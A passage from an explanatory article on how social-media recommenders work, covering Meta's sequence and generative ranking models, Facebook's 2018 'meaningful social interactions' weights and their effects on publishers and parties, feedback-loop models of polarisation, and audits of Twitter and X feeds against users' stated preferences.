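These gains came from several technical changes, including the use of sequence models. Older recommenders mostly used summaries of a user's past activity, such as the number of cooking videos the person liked last month. A sequence model processes the individual events in order, such as finishing a video about bread, skipping a football clip, and then sending a friend a video about sailing. Sequence models often use the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. When scoring a new sailing video, a transformer can give more weight to the earlier sailing video than to the football clip.

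A longer history helps because people return to old interests. Somebody who watches 200 short videos a day fills a history of 1,000 events in less than a week. If that person watches sailing videos only in summer, the history will contain none by winter, and the model will have to learn the interest again the next year.

Computing demands limit how much of a person's history a recommendation system can use. A standard transformer compares every event with every other, so doubling the length of the history requires about four times as many comparisons, and the result has to be ready before the user notices a delay. The record-setting release for Reels therefore combined an architecture that uses more of each person's history with a faster way of computing predictions.

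Meta had already tried longer histories for ads, doubling their length in its main ad-ranking model in 2025. Meta said this, together with more training capacity and data, raised ad conversions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Li later told investors that Meta was still lengthening the histories for posts and videos and adding more detail about each item. A history that records only "a food video" doesn't show whether the person watched for the recipe or the cook.

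### Ranking Reels as a sequence

Until recently, Instagram's ranking model scored every Reel separately, as if the user were going to see no others. Li attributed part of the 4% gain to a new architecture that ranks several Reels together as a sequence. (She also credited richer data on watch time, without explaining what was new about it.)

Scoring each video separately ignores how watching one affects interest in the next. In an invented example, a user has a 60% chance of finishing any one of three bread videos and a 50% chance of finishing a comedy clip. Ranked by these scores, the bread videos take the first three places. But the user tires of bread, so the chance falls to 45% for the second bread video and 30% for the third. On average, the user finishes 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.35 of the three videos. Putting the comedy clip between two bread videos raises the average to 0.60 + 0.50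 + 0.45 = 1.55.

Platforms have long handled repetition with fixed rules, such as a limit on posts by the same author. A sequence model can learn how much repetition each person likes. Someone planning a kitchen, for example, may be glad to see ten kitchens in a row. But the model can't compare every possible list, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick and arrange ten Reels out of 100. It has to build the list step by step or compare a limited number of candidate lists, and Meta hasn't told investors which method it uses.

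The company also has not disclosed what the model maximises over the sequence. This matters for users because, depending on that goal, the same method could produce a varied and satisfying ten minutes or the order that makes it hardest to stop.

### New videos and language-model labels

A newly posted video has no engagement for a recommendation system to learn from, which engineers call the cold-start problem. The usual solution is to show the video to a small audience first and see how they react, but a clip about last night's match may be out of date by the time the results are in.

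Meta said its largest ranking models could now identify promising Reels as soon as people posted them, thanks to faster data systems and better modelling of new videos. More than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier. Hutchinson reports that almost 45% of recommended Reels were less than a day old in the third quarter of 2026, up by more than 11 percentage points in three months.

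Large language models help recommend new posts because they can describe a post before anyone has reacted to it. Suppose someone posts a video of themselves fixing a bicycle chain without speaking, with only the caption "finally!!" A system that matches words can't use that caption, but a model that can interpret the images may label the video as bicycle repair for beginners, with a calm tone. The recommender can then offer it to people who have watched other repair videos.

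By mid-2026, such a model was labelling every public Reel and feed post on Instagram for attributes such as topic and tone. Meta uses the labels to retrieve and rank posts and to enforce its content rules. Li said that language models also improved the training data, and that agents built on them helped test ranking changes. Threads benefited from language models earlier. In mid-2025, Meta said they already accounted for a meaningful share of the extra time people spent on that app because of better ranking.

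Better descriptions of posts don't change what the recommender is optimized for. A label such as "calm" could help Instagram find relaxing videos for someone who wants to wind down. But if the ranking score rewards only watching and sharing, the system will use the label only to predict those actions more accurately.

### Recommenders trained like language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. A generative recommender learns in much the same way, by predicting what comes next in the history of what a person watched, liked and skipped.

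The best-known public results come from Meta researchers. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe a generative recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. It improved metrics in live tests by 12.4% and went into use in several parts of a platform with billions of users. The researchers also found that most industry recommenders stop improving with more computing power, whereas theirs kept improving over a thousandfold range of training compute.

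The improvement followed a power law, one of the patterns that AI researchers call scaling laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the model's error by the same proportion. If that proportion were 5%, for example, a thousand times as much computing would reduce the error by about 14%, since 0.95³ = 0.857. Each further gain takes much more computing, but the gains are predictable, so a company can estimate what a larger model will achieve before paying for it.

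In July 2026, Li reported that Meta had continuously trained a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws", but she gave no numbers. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts, and better predictions don't increase viewing time at a fixed rate. A recommender that already predicts well may have little viewing time left to gain, especially from people who are about to go to bed.

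Meta first used a generative model for ad retrieval. The older system scores each possible ad separately, while the new one considers the ads and the user's preferences together and predicts the best match. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that three giant transformers ran the recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and advertising, and that Meta was working on combining them into one.

Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) goes further, describing a single generative model that replaces the usual series of retrieval and ranking stages for short videos. The model picks the next video by generating a short code for it, and similar videos have similar codes. When the system handled a quarter of requests, time spent rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% on its lighter version. These gains are far smaller than the percentages in Meta's calls, but they are more informative because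 the report describes the experiment and states what it measured.

### What outsiders can't check

Meta tells investors the percentage gains but not how many minutes they represent. It also leaves out how long each test ran, how large the random error was, whether the gain lasted and how many other changes failed. Securities law makes it risky for a company to mislead its investors, so Meta probably didn't invent the figures. But a company that tracks dozens of measures can report whichever did best, and Meta has switched between highlighting time on the whole app, views, sessions and time on Reels. A single measure reported every quarter would be far more useful.

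The number of ads Meta shows is a partial check. It grew by 11% over the year to the second quarter of 2025 and by 14% over the following year. That fits with people spending more time on the apps, but Meta also gained users and changed how many ads it shows per visit. Revenue is a weaker check because it also depends on ad prices. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%, but costs rose by 68% and operating profit fell by 37%. Those costs include legal expenses and AI work that has little to do with the feed, so they don't show whether better recommendations earn more than they cost.

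YouTube's best-known figure is no easier to interpret. In January 2018, Neal Mohan, then its head of product, said that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching. That doesn't mean people would watch 70% less without recommendations, because some would search for the same videos or go straight to channels they know.

An average also doesn't show who is spending the extra time. An average increase of 36 seconds of Reels per person could mean 36 more seconds for everyone, or 12 more minutes for one user in twenty and no change for the rest. In the second case, some of those users may be people who already struggle to stop using their phones. Meta can check this in its data by age, earlier use and time of day, but it gives investors only the average.

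### What the company says users and creators gain

Meta presents the extra time as evidence that people like what they see. Li, for example, described increases in time spent and resharing as strong signs that content was better matched to users. Resharing is more convincing, because a person has to think a video is worth a friend's attention. Neither is evidence that people were glad afterwards, and the calls didn't include results from satisfaction surveys. Meta has also given users more direct control, including a page on Instagram where they can describe what they want to see.

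At the end of 2025, Meta was using AI to translate and dub videos into nine languages, and hundreds of millions of people watched the dubbed videos every day. Dubbing can help a viewer in Brazil follow a carpenter in Japan, and it gives the carpenter an audience that the language barrier used to exclude. Meta said that dubbing had also increased time spent on Instagram.

Creators benefit when the recommender favours original posts over copies, and 75% of Instagram's recommendations in the United States came from original posts by the end of 2025. Recommending new videos sooner should help people who have few followers, since a good clip no longer needs an existing audience to start getting views. But Meta hasn't reported how many small creators gained views or income.

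Some creators probably also lost out. In Instagram's main feed, the share of recommendations that go to posts less than a day old more than doubled in a year. Time spent on the app almost certainly grew far less than that, so older posts are probably getting fewer views. Someone who spends two weeks on a tutorial, hoping people will watch it for months, now has a reason to make quicker posts every day instead.

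## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: how ranking, users and publishers shape one another

In January 2018, Facebook (now Meta) changed its main feed to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released more than 1,300 internal documents, which include the weights Facebook chose and what its researchers thought of the results. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have published many of the originals in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Few ranking changes have such a full public record of how a recommender, its users and the people who make content react to one another.

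### The aim and the weights

Mark Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, warned publishers and businesses in *Bringing People Closer Together* that fewer people would see their posts, particularly posts that seldom drew comments or reactions.

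Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, according to the documents reviewed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives were compatible. One employee remarked in a training video that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

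Facebook then had to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction, and it developed the first set of weights in just over a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave people extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts they would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

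| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The press accounts agree on most of these figures but differ on replies to invitations. Hagey and Horwitz list some replies at 5 points and others at 30, while Metz and CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* give 15. The figure of 15 points for an ordinary comment comes from CBS News. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports a matching value: until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

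Facebook multiplied the points for each interaction by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A six-word insult from a stranger could therefore earn 9 points (30 × 0.3), while a friend's like earned 1 if interactions between friends counted in full. Facebook ranked posts by the points it expected them to generate, and judged the feed by the points it produced.

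By that standard the change worked, at least at first. In tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that found people spent more time looking at the feed. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

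### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Even if every share and comment came from a stranger and no comment counted as significant, the post would have earned (13,000 × 5 + 16,000 × 15) × 0.3 = 91,500 points. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals, meanwhile, had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

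BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But when Facebook's researchers looked into the complaint, they found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments were more negative. That pattern doesn't prove that angry comments cause clicks, because a provocative headline can attract both, but the distinction hardly matters to a publisher deciding what to write next.

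Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative and attributed the shift to the ranking change. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but used what worked, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

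The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own output, and parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their choices. A count of the posts would be stronger evidence. Still, parties in several countries independently admitted to behaviour that makes them look bad.

Evidence from outside the company is more limited. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a 2022 study of posts by local party branches in the United States. By the first half of 2019, shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to shares of Democratic posts, even though the Democrats posted more. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible, but they couldn't establish the cause, and the shift began towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced the change.

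Publishers who adapted to the 2018 rules lost their gains when Facebook later turned away from news altogether. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) traces the decline in news visibility through hundreds of company announcements and nearly two billion user reactions.

### Repairs, and the angry reaction

Facebook's staff focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear high in someone's feed because it was likely to start arguments among strangers. In tests, weakening this part of the formula for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

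The team then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the work, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had become a guardrail metric as well as a goal, so a change meant to fix the MSI formula could be blocked for lowering MSI too much.

Facebook took longer to address the problem with the angry reaction. In 2017, it had given all emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed more feeling. Zuckerberg suggested that people use the angry reaction to show dislike, although the ranking system counted it in favor of showing them similar posts. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

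Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook cut the weight from 5 to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020, and to zero that September. CBS News mentions only the cuts to 1.5 and zero, and dates the cut to 1.5 to January 2020. An internal post that Metz saw gave about 1 October as the date for the cut to zero. Staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. The steady activity is less surprising given how few reactions were angry. In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions were worth only about 3% as much as likes in total. They were concentrated on the worst posts, so no longer counting them changed those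 posts' ranking a great deal and most others' very little.

The formula also had no upper limit on scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts scored as high as a billion. Even when Facebook halved the score of such a post because it looked harmful, the post stayed at the top of the feed.

Facebook did not dispute the weights. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some countries had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) rejected the charge that Facebook ignores inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good.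 That is true in general, but reducing the weight of the angry reaction did not measurably reduce activity, and the company took more than a year to adopt this fix after staff first proposed it.

Facebook's researchers claimed that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to become more negative. Stone makes a fair point about long-term divisions, but is responding to a stronger claim than theirs.

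### Three feedback loops

Facebook's ranking, its users and its publishers influenced one another through three feedback loops, which people often run together under the name "the algorithm":

- In the data loop, the recommender learns from clicks on posts that it chose to show.
- In the user loop, what people see changes their tastes or habits, and so changes what they click on later.
- In the producer loop, publishers and creators make more of whatever ranks well.

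Each loop needs a different remedy, so it helps to look at cases where only one is at work. In 2019, Facebook researchers created a test account for an invented conservative American, "Carol Smith", and had it engage only with what Facebook recommended. Within days, the recommendations included the QAnon conspiracy theory. The data loop must have caused this shift, because a test account has no tastes to change and publishers don't rewrite their posts for one reader. The test doesn't show how often this happens to real people, who also ignore recommendations, follow their friends and close the app.

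Comments give the ranking system especially misleading data. A Facebook researcher pointed out in 2019 that people who comment to complain about a post don't realise that the system counts the complaint as meaningful engagement and will show them similar posts.

### How a small lead grows

The data loop can produce a hit out of nothing but luck. Take two equally good videos, A and B. By chance, A gets 60% of the first clicks. The recommender takes this as a sign of quality and gives the leader more than its proportional share of exposure, because it ranks A first and people look mostly at the top. If s is A's share of the clicks so far, let its share of exposure in the next round be:

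Exposure share = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

For s = 0.6 this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The videos are equally good, so viewers click on each at the same rate, and A also gets 69% of the clicks. That figure goes into the formula for the next round.

| Round | A's share of exposure | B's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| First clicks | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

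After three rounds, anyone who looked at the clicks would conclude that A was far better. If B had been lucky at the start instead, it would have won by the same margin. This result depends on the squares in the formula, which are an assumption. If exposure were proportional to past clicks, A would stay at 60%, so an early lead grows only when the ranking exaggerates differences.

Dividing clicks by views would reveal the mistake. If both videos get a click from 4% of the people who see them, they are equally attractive. But the system needs enough views of B to measure its click rate, and by the third round it has almost stopped showing B. Random exploration solves this by reserving some exposure for items the recommender wouldn't otherwise pick. Suppose the system splits 10% of its exposure evenly between the two videos and uses the formula for the rest. A then levels off at about 95% of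 the views. That is still badly unequal, but B gets about 50,000 of every million views, which is plenty to show that its click rate is as good as A's.

Exploration therefore does little unless engineers use the unbiased data it produces, for instance by giving each click more weight when the system was less likely to show the item. Exploration also gives some users worse recommendations in the meantime, and a short A/B test will show this harm more readily than the benefit.

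The data loop can also make people's choices more alike. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users with known tastes and compared several recommenders with an ideal one. When the recommenders kept retraining on behaviour they had already influenced, users' choices became more similar than their tastes warranted, and the users were no better off for it. Because the researchers set the tastes themselves, the simulation can show that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Instagram or YouTube.

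### When tastes change too

In the example of the two videos, viewers liked both equally throughout. The user loop begins when watching A makes people want more of it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as rising after a click and falling when the user sees the item and passes over it. Under fairly general conditions, interests in the model drift towards extremes instead of settling.

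In the simulations, a recommender that knew users' interests exactly pushed them to extremes much faster than one that chose at random. Better prediction, which engineers normally count as progress, speeds up this loop. The remedies that worked best were continual random exploration and a growing stock of items.

A recommender may also get more videos completed by changing users' tastes. Suppose a user has varied tastes and finishes half the videos that suit them, so a session of 100 videos produces 50 completions. The recommender could instead start with 20 angry political clips to get the user used to them, even though the user finishes only 30% of these. If the user then finishes 80% of the next 80 such clips, the total is 6 + 64 = 70. A system that learns to maximise completions over all 100 videos is rewarded for this strategy, even if no engineer intended it, while a system that considers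 only the next video is not.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They propose that companies train a model of how preferences change on past user behaviour, and use it to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. Engineers can then penalise changes that go too far beyond "safe shifts", such as the shifts that would have happened without the recommender's influence. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

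It is hard to decide which shifts are unwelcome. A recommender that introduces someone to jazz has also changed that person, who is probably glad of it. The incentive also complicates the case for long-term metrics, which reward a system for any lasting habit it creates, including habits the user regrets.

### A model of ranking and extremes

*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026), uses a model to examine whether giving more weight to sharing pushes a feed towards extremes. Users in the model want to learn about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their rough opinions form a bell curve around the truth, as do the positions of the news items.

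The model assumes that people click more on items near the top of the ranking, and that most prefer items from their own side, though they can't tell how extreme an item is until they open it. After reading an item, they may "highlight" it (like or share it), but only if it lies within half a standard deviation of their own opinion. In the model, people with extreme opinions highlight far more often. In a basic version of the formula, someone one standard deviation from the centre is willing to highlight suitable items 39% of the time, someone two away 86%, and someone exactly in the middle never.

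The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a highlight adds a further η (the Greek letter eta), the weight the platform chooses. In the long run, the traffic to items at position y is roughly proportional to:

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such items are, and μ(y) is how readily people highlight them. If η is zero, highlights have no effect, and people mostly read moderate items because most items are moderate. Suppose moderate items are five times as common as extreme ones, and μ is 0.05 for moderate items and 0.30 for extreme ones. When η is zero, extreme items get one-sixth of the traffic. When η is 30, the ratio of moderate to extreme traffic is 5 × 2.5 to 1 × 10, so extreme items get 44%.

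Germano and colleagues define misinformation as the average distance between what people read and the truth, and polarisation as the gap between what the two sides read. When the weight η went from 0 to 100 in their simulations, misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement will choose a high weight. The economists suggest taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a lower weight more profitable. They also find that personalising the ranking to each side raises polarisation further but has almost no effect on misinformation.

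The feed becomes more extreme even though the news items in this model never change, so any adaptation like the Polish party's would add to this effect. Nobody has to want this result, because the likes and shares of a vocal minority determine what everyone else sees first.

The conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions: that people at the extremes highlight more often than people in the middle, and that most people hold opinions near the truth. If people in the middle highlighted as often, a higher weight would reduce both misinformation and polarisation, because they would push accurate items up. The economists cite data on 10 million American Facebook users in which sharing of national news and politics was concentrated at the political extremes, but sharing of sport and entertainment was not. A tax on every like would therefore make some feeds worse, and they discuss taxing only likes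 on subjects such as politics and health.

The model also places the truth near the middle of opinion, so extreme items are inaccurate by definition. That may suit a question such as how well a minister is doing, but on some questions one side is right. The results can change when the truth lies far from the line dividing the two sides.

### What the surveys add

To test the model, the economists treated the 2018 change as a jump in η and compared political opinions before and after it. They used Ipsos polls from June 2017 to June 2018 for Italy and six Pew surveys from 2016 to 2019 for the United States. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they checked whether opinions changed more among people exposed to Facebook than among others over the same period.

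| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | People who used the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who didn't | Users of other social media |
| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| Share with non-moderate views before | 36% | 19% |
| Extra rise in the exposed group | 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points | 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points |

"Non-moderate" is a broader category in Italy, where it includes anyone who chose "left" or "right" rather than "centre-left" or "centre-right". In the American surveys it means "very liberal" or "very conservative".

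The Italian data also include a measure of affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards its rivals. Affective polarisation rose by an extra 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. This is a small effect, although the figure given in the article's text is around 0.9 standard deviations.

The results fit the model, but other explanations fit them nearly as well. The Italian polls didn't ask about Facebook, so general internet use serves as a proxy for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the effect on political views became statistically significant only from the third month after the ranking change. Excluding January to March made the estimates larger, if anything, but the election could still have affected internet users' views after March.

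The American surveys identify Facebook users directly. In the strictest version of the analysis, these users were about 5 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to hold non-moderate views before the change, and about 2 points more likely afterwards. However, the surveys came at irregular intervals, which makes it hard to check whether the two groups were already diverging, and the lowest of the four estimates isn't statistically significant. A bigger problem is that Facebook changed several things at once in 2018, including how much people saw from friends and from publishers, so no survey could isolate the effect of the weight on sharing.

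Randomised experiments on Facebook's feed in 2020 changed what people saw without measurably changing their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short, and that changing the feed for a few users doesn't change how publishers and other users behave. The second point is a real limit of such experiments, but the survey results are still not strong evidence. There is better evidence that the 2018 change altered what parties and publishers posted than that it altered what voters believed.

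### When software makes the posts

The Polish party's staff had to write every negative post themselves. Image and video generators remove that limit on the producer loop. In July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's new models, Muse Image and Muse Video, would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the posts people now get from friends and creators. He expected this to make the apps more useful and engaging, but Meta gave no test results to support the forecast.

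Volume matters because a ranking picks the best of what is available. Suppose the predicted engagement of videos on some subject follows a bell curve. The best of ten videos scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Part of that lead is prediction error, for the same reason that winning A/B tests look better than they are. If the correlation between predicted and actual engagement is 0.5, the real lead of the best of a thousand is about 1.6 standard deviations, still twice the 0.8 for the best of ten.

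Generators can also shorten the time a producer needs to learn what ranks well. BuzzFeed took months to work out what the 2018 formula rewarded. Advertisers already have a faster method. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, and a newer tool uses data on how past ads performed to shape the next ones. Applied to ordinary posts, the same method would let a generator try hundreds of variations on a subject and keep the ones that hold people longest. The posts could become angrier or harder to stop watching without anyone deciding that they should.

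Some viewers would benefit a good deal. For example, a generator could make videos about repairing one rare model of sewing machine for the few hundred people who want them, when few such videos are made now. A growing stock of items was also one of the remedies in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, but there the new items gave users something different to turn to. A generator that learns from past engagement will mostly produce items similar to those that already ranked well, and adding large numbers of them can leave a feed as narrow as before.

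## The Twitter audit of 2023: engagement compared with what users say they want

Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows how publishers and political parties adapt to a ranking, but not whether users want the posts it picks for them. Outside researchers asked Twitter users about this in February 2023. They compared revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) with stated preferences (what people say they want). In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that the two differed for political tweets.

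### Two timelines for each user

The researchers recruited people through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays for online tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while a cover hid the page from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements.

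Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets however the timeline is ordered. Comparing the ranked timeline with a chronological one therefore separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the person chose to follow.

Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both timelines, mixed in random order. On average, about two tweets appeared in both, so each person judged roughly 18. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), lists the questions. Participants rated how angry, anxious, sad and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel those emotions. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Finally, they said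 whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering no, indifferent or yes.

The survey took about half an hour and paid $10, and people could take part once in each of four rounds. People agreed to take part 2,504 times. After technical failures, dropouts and failed attention checks, 1,730 usable responses from 806 people remained. The participants were younger than American Twitter users overall and more Democratic (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey from 2020).

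### Angrier tweets that people didn't ask for

The table shows the differences between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations. If timelines follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 moves an average timeline from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
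| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers published their plan in advance, and these results remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. Using GPT-4, a language model, to label the tweets' content gave similar results. Non-political tweets counted as zero for hostility and feelings about each side, so those figures can also rise when a timeline contains more political tweets. That can't explain the increase in anger, which was also higher when only political tweets were compared.

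The ranked timeline made readers feel more of all four emotions the study measured. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether a ranking brings users back.

Participants slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm overall, but among political tweets they preferred those from the chronological timeline. The algorithm presumably did better on other subjects, such as entertainment and hobbies. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the app with the ranked timeline, so the ranking was a much clearer success by users' behaviour than by their stated preferences.

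The audit recorded how people felt right after reading a tweet, so it can't show whether their attitudes change over weeks. Some later experiments did show this, including one with nearly 5,000 users that Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because Twitter's ranking had for years affected whom people followed and what they wrote. The audit may therefore understate the algorithm's full effect on content.

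### Ranking by the answers

The researchers built a third timeline for each person from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring, breaking ties at random. This part of the study was exploratory, meaning it wasn't in the published plan.

Tweets in the new timeline expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's ranking. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new timeline showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side. It also did no better than Twitter's at improving how people felt about their opponents.

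Ranking posts by what people say they want can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study that found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own group. People may endorse favouring their own political side when they think about it, whereas favouring their own race may be more of a reflex.

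This drawback might shrink if the ranking had more tweets to choose from. It had to fill ten places from about 18 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, and those may not have included any polite tweets from the other side. Even with this small pool, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

### Personal values on X

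A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured users' broader values instead of their opinions about single tweets. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, who filled in a questionnaire on the 19 basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and rule-following. A browser extension collected their ranked "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed.

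A language model trained on people's ratings then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. Posts about rule-following, tradition and the security of society gained exposure, while posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature lost it.

The researchers compared this with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with those common in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking amplified.

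| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A repeat of the study again found a negative figure for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

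A negative correlation can occur even when most of the feed fits a person's values. If 80% of the posts from followed accounts fit someone's values but only 70% of the posts in the ranked feed do, the ranking has reduced the share that fits.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it and argue again. Anger would then drive the same data loop as in Facebook's "Carol Smith" test.

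The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of actions, which would be about 65 replies. They say the mechanism needs a causal test. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offers some support. Quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he called the reply prediction the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. X had since given the prediction 15 times more weight for friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but he offered no data.

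Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the result in two ways. It claims that people engage more with content they disagree with, although likes and reposts show the reverse. It also claims that feeds drift further from users' values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. This drift would matter a great deal if recommenders improved faster, but the study didn't compare weaker algorithms with stronger ones.

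### How the grouping of users changes an audit

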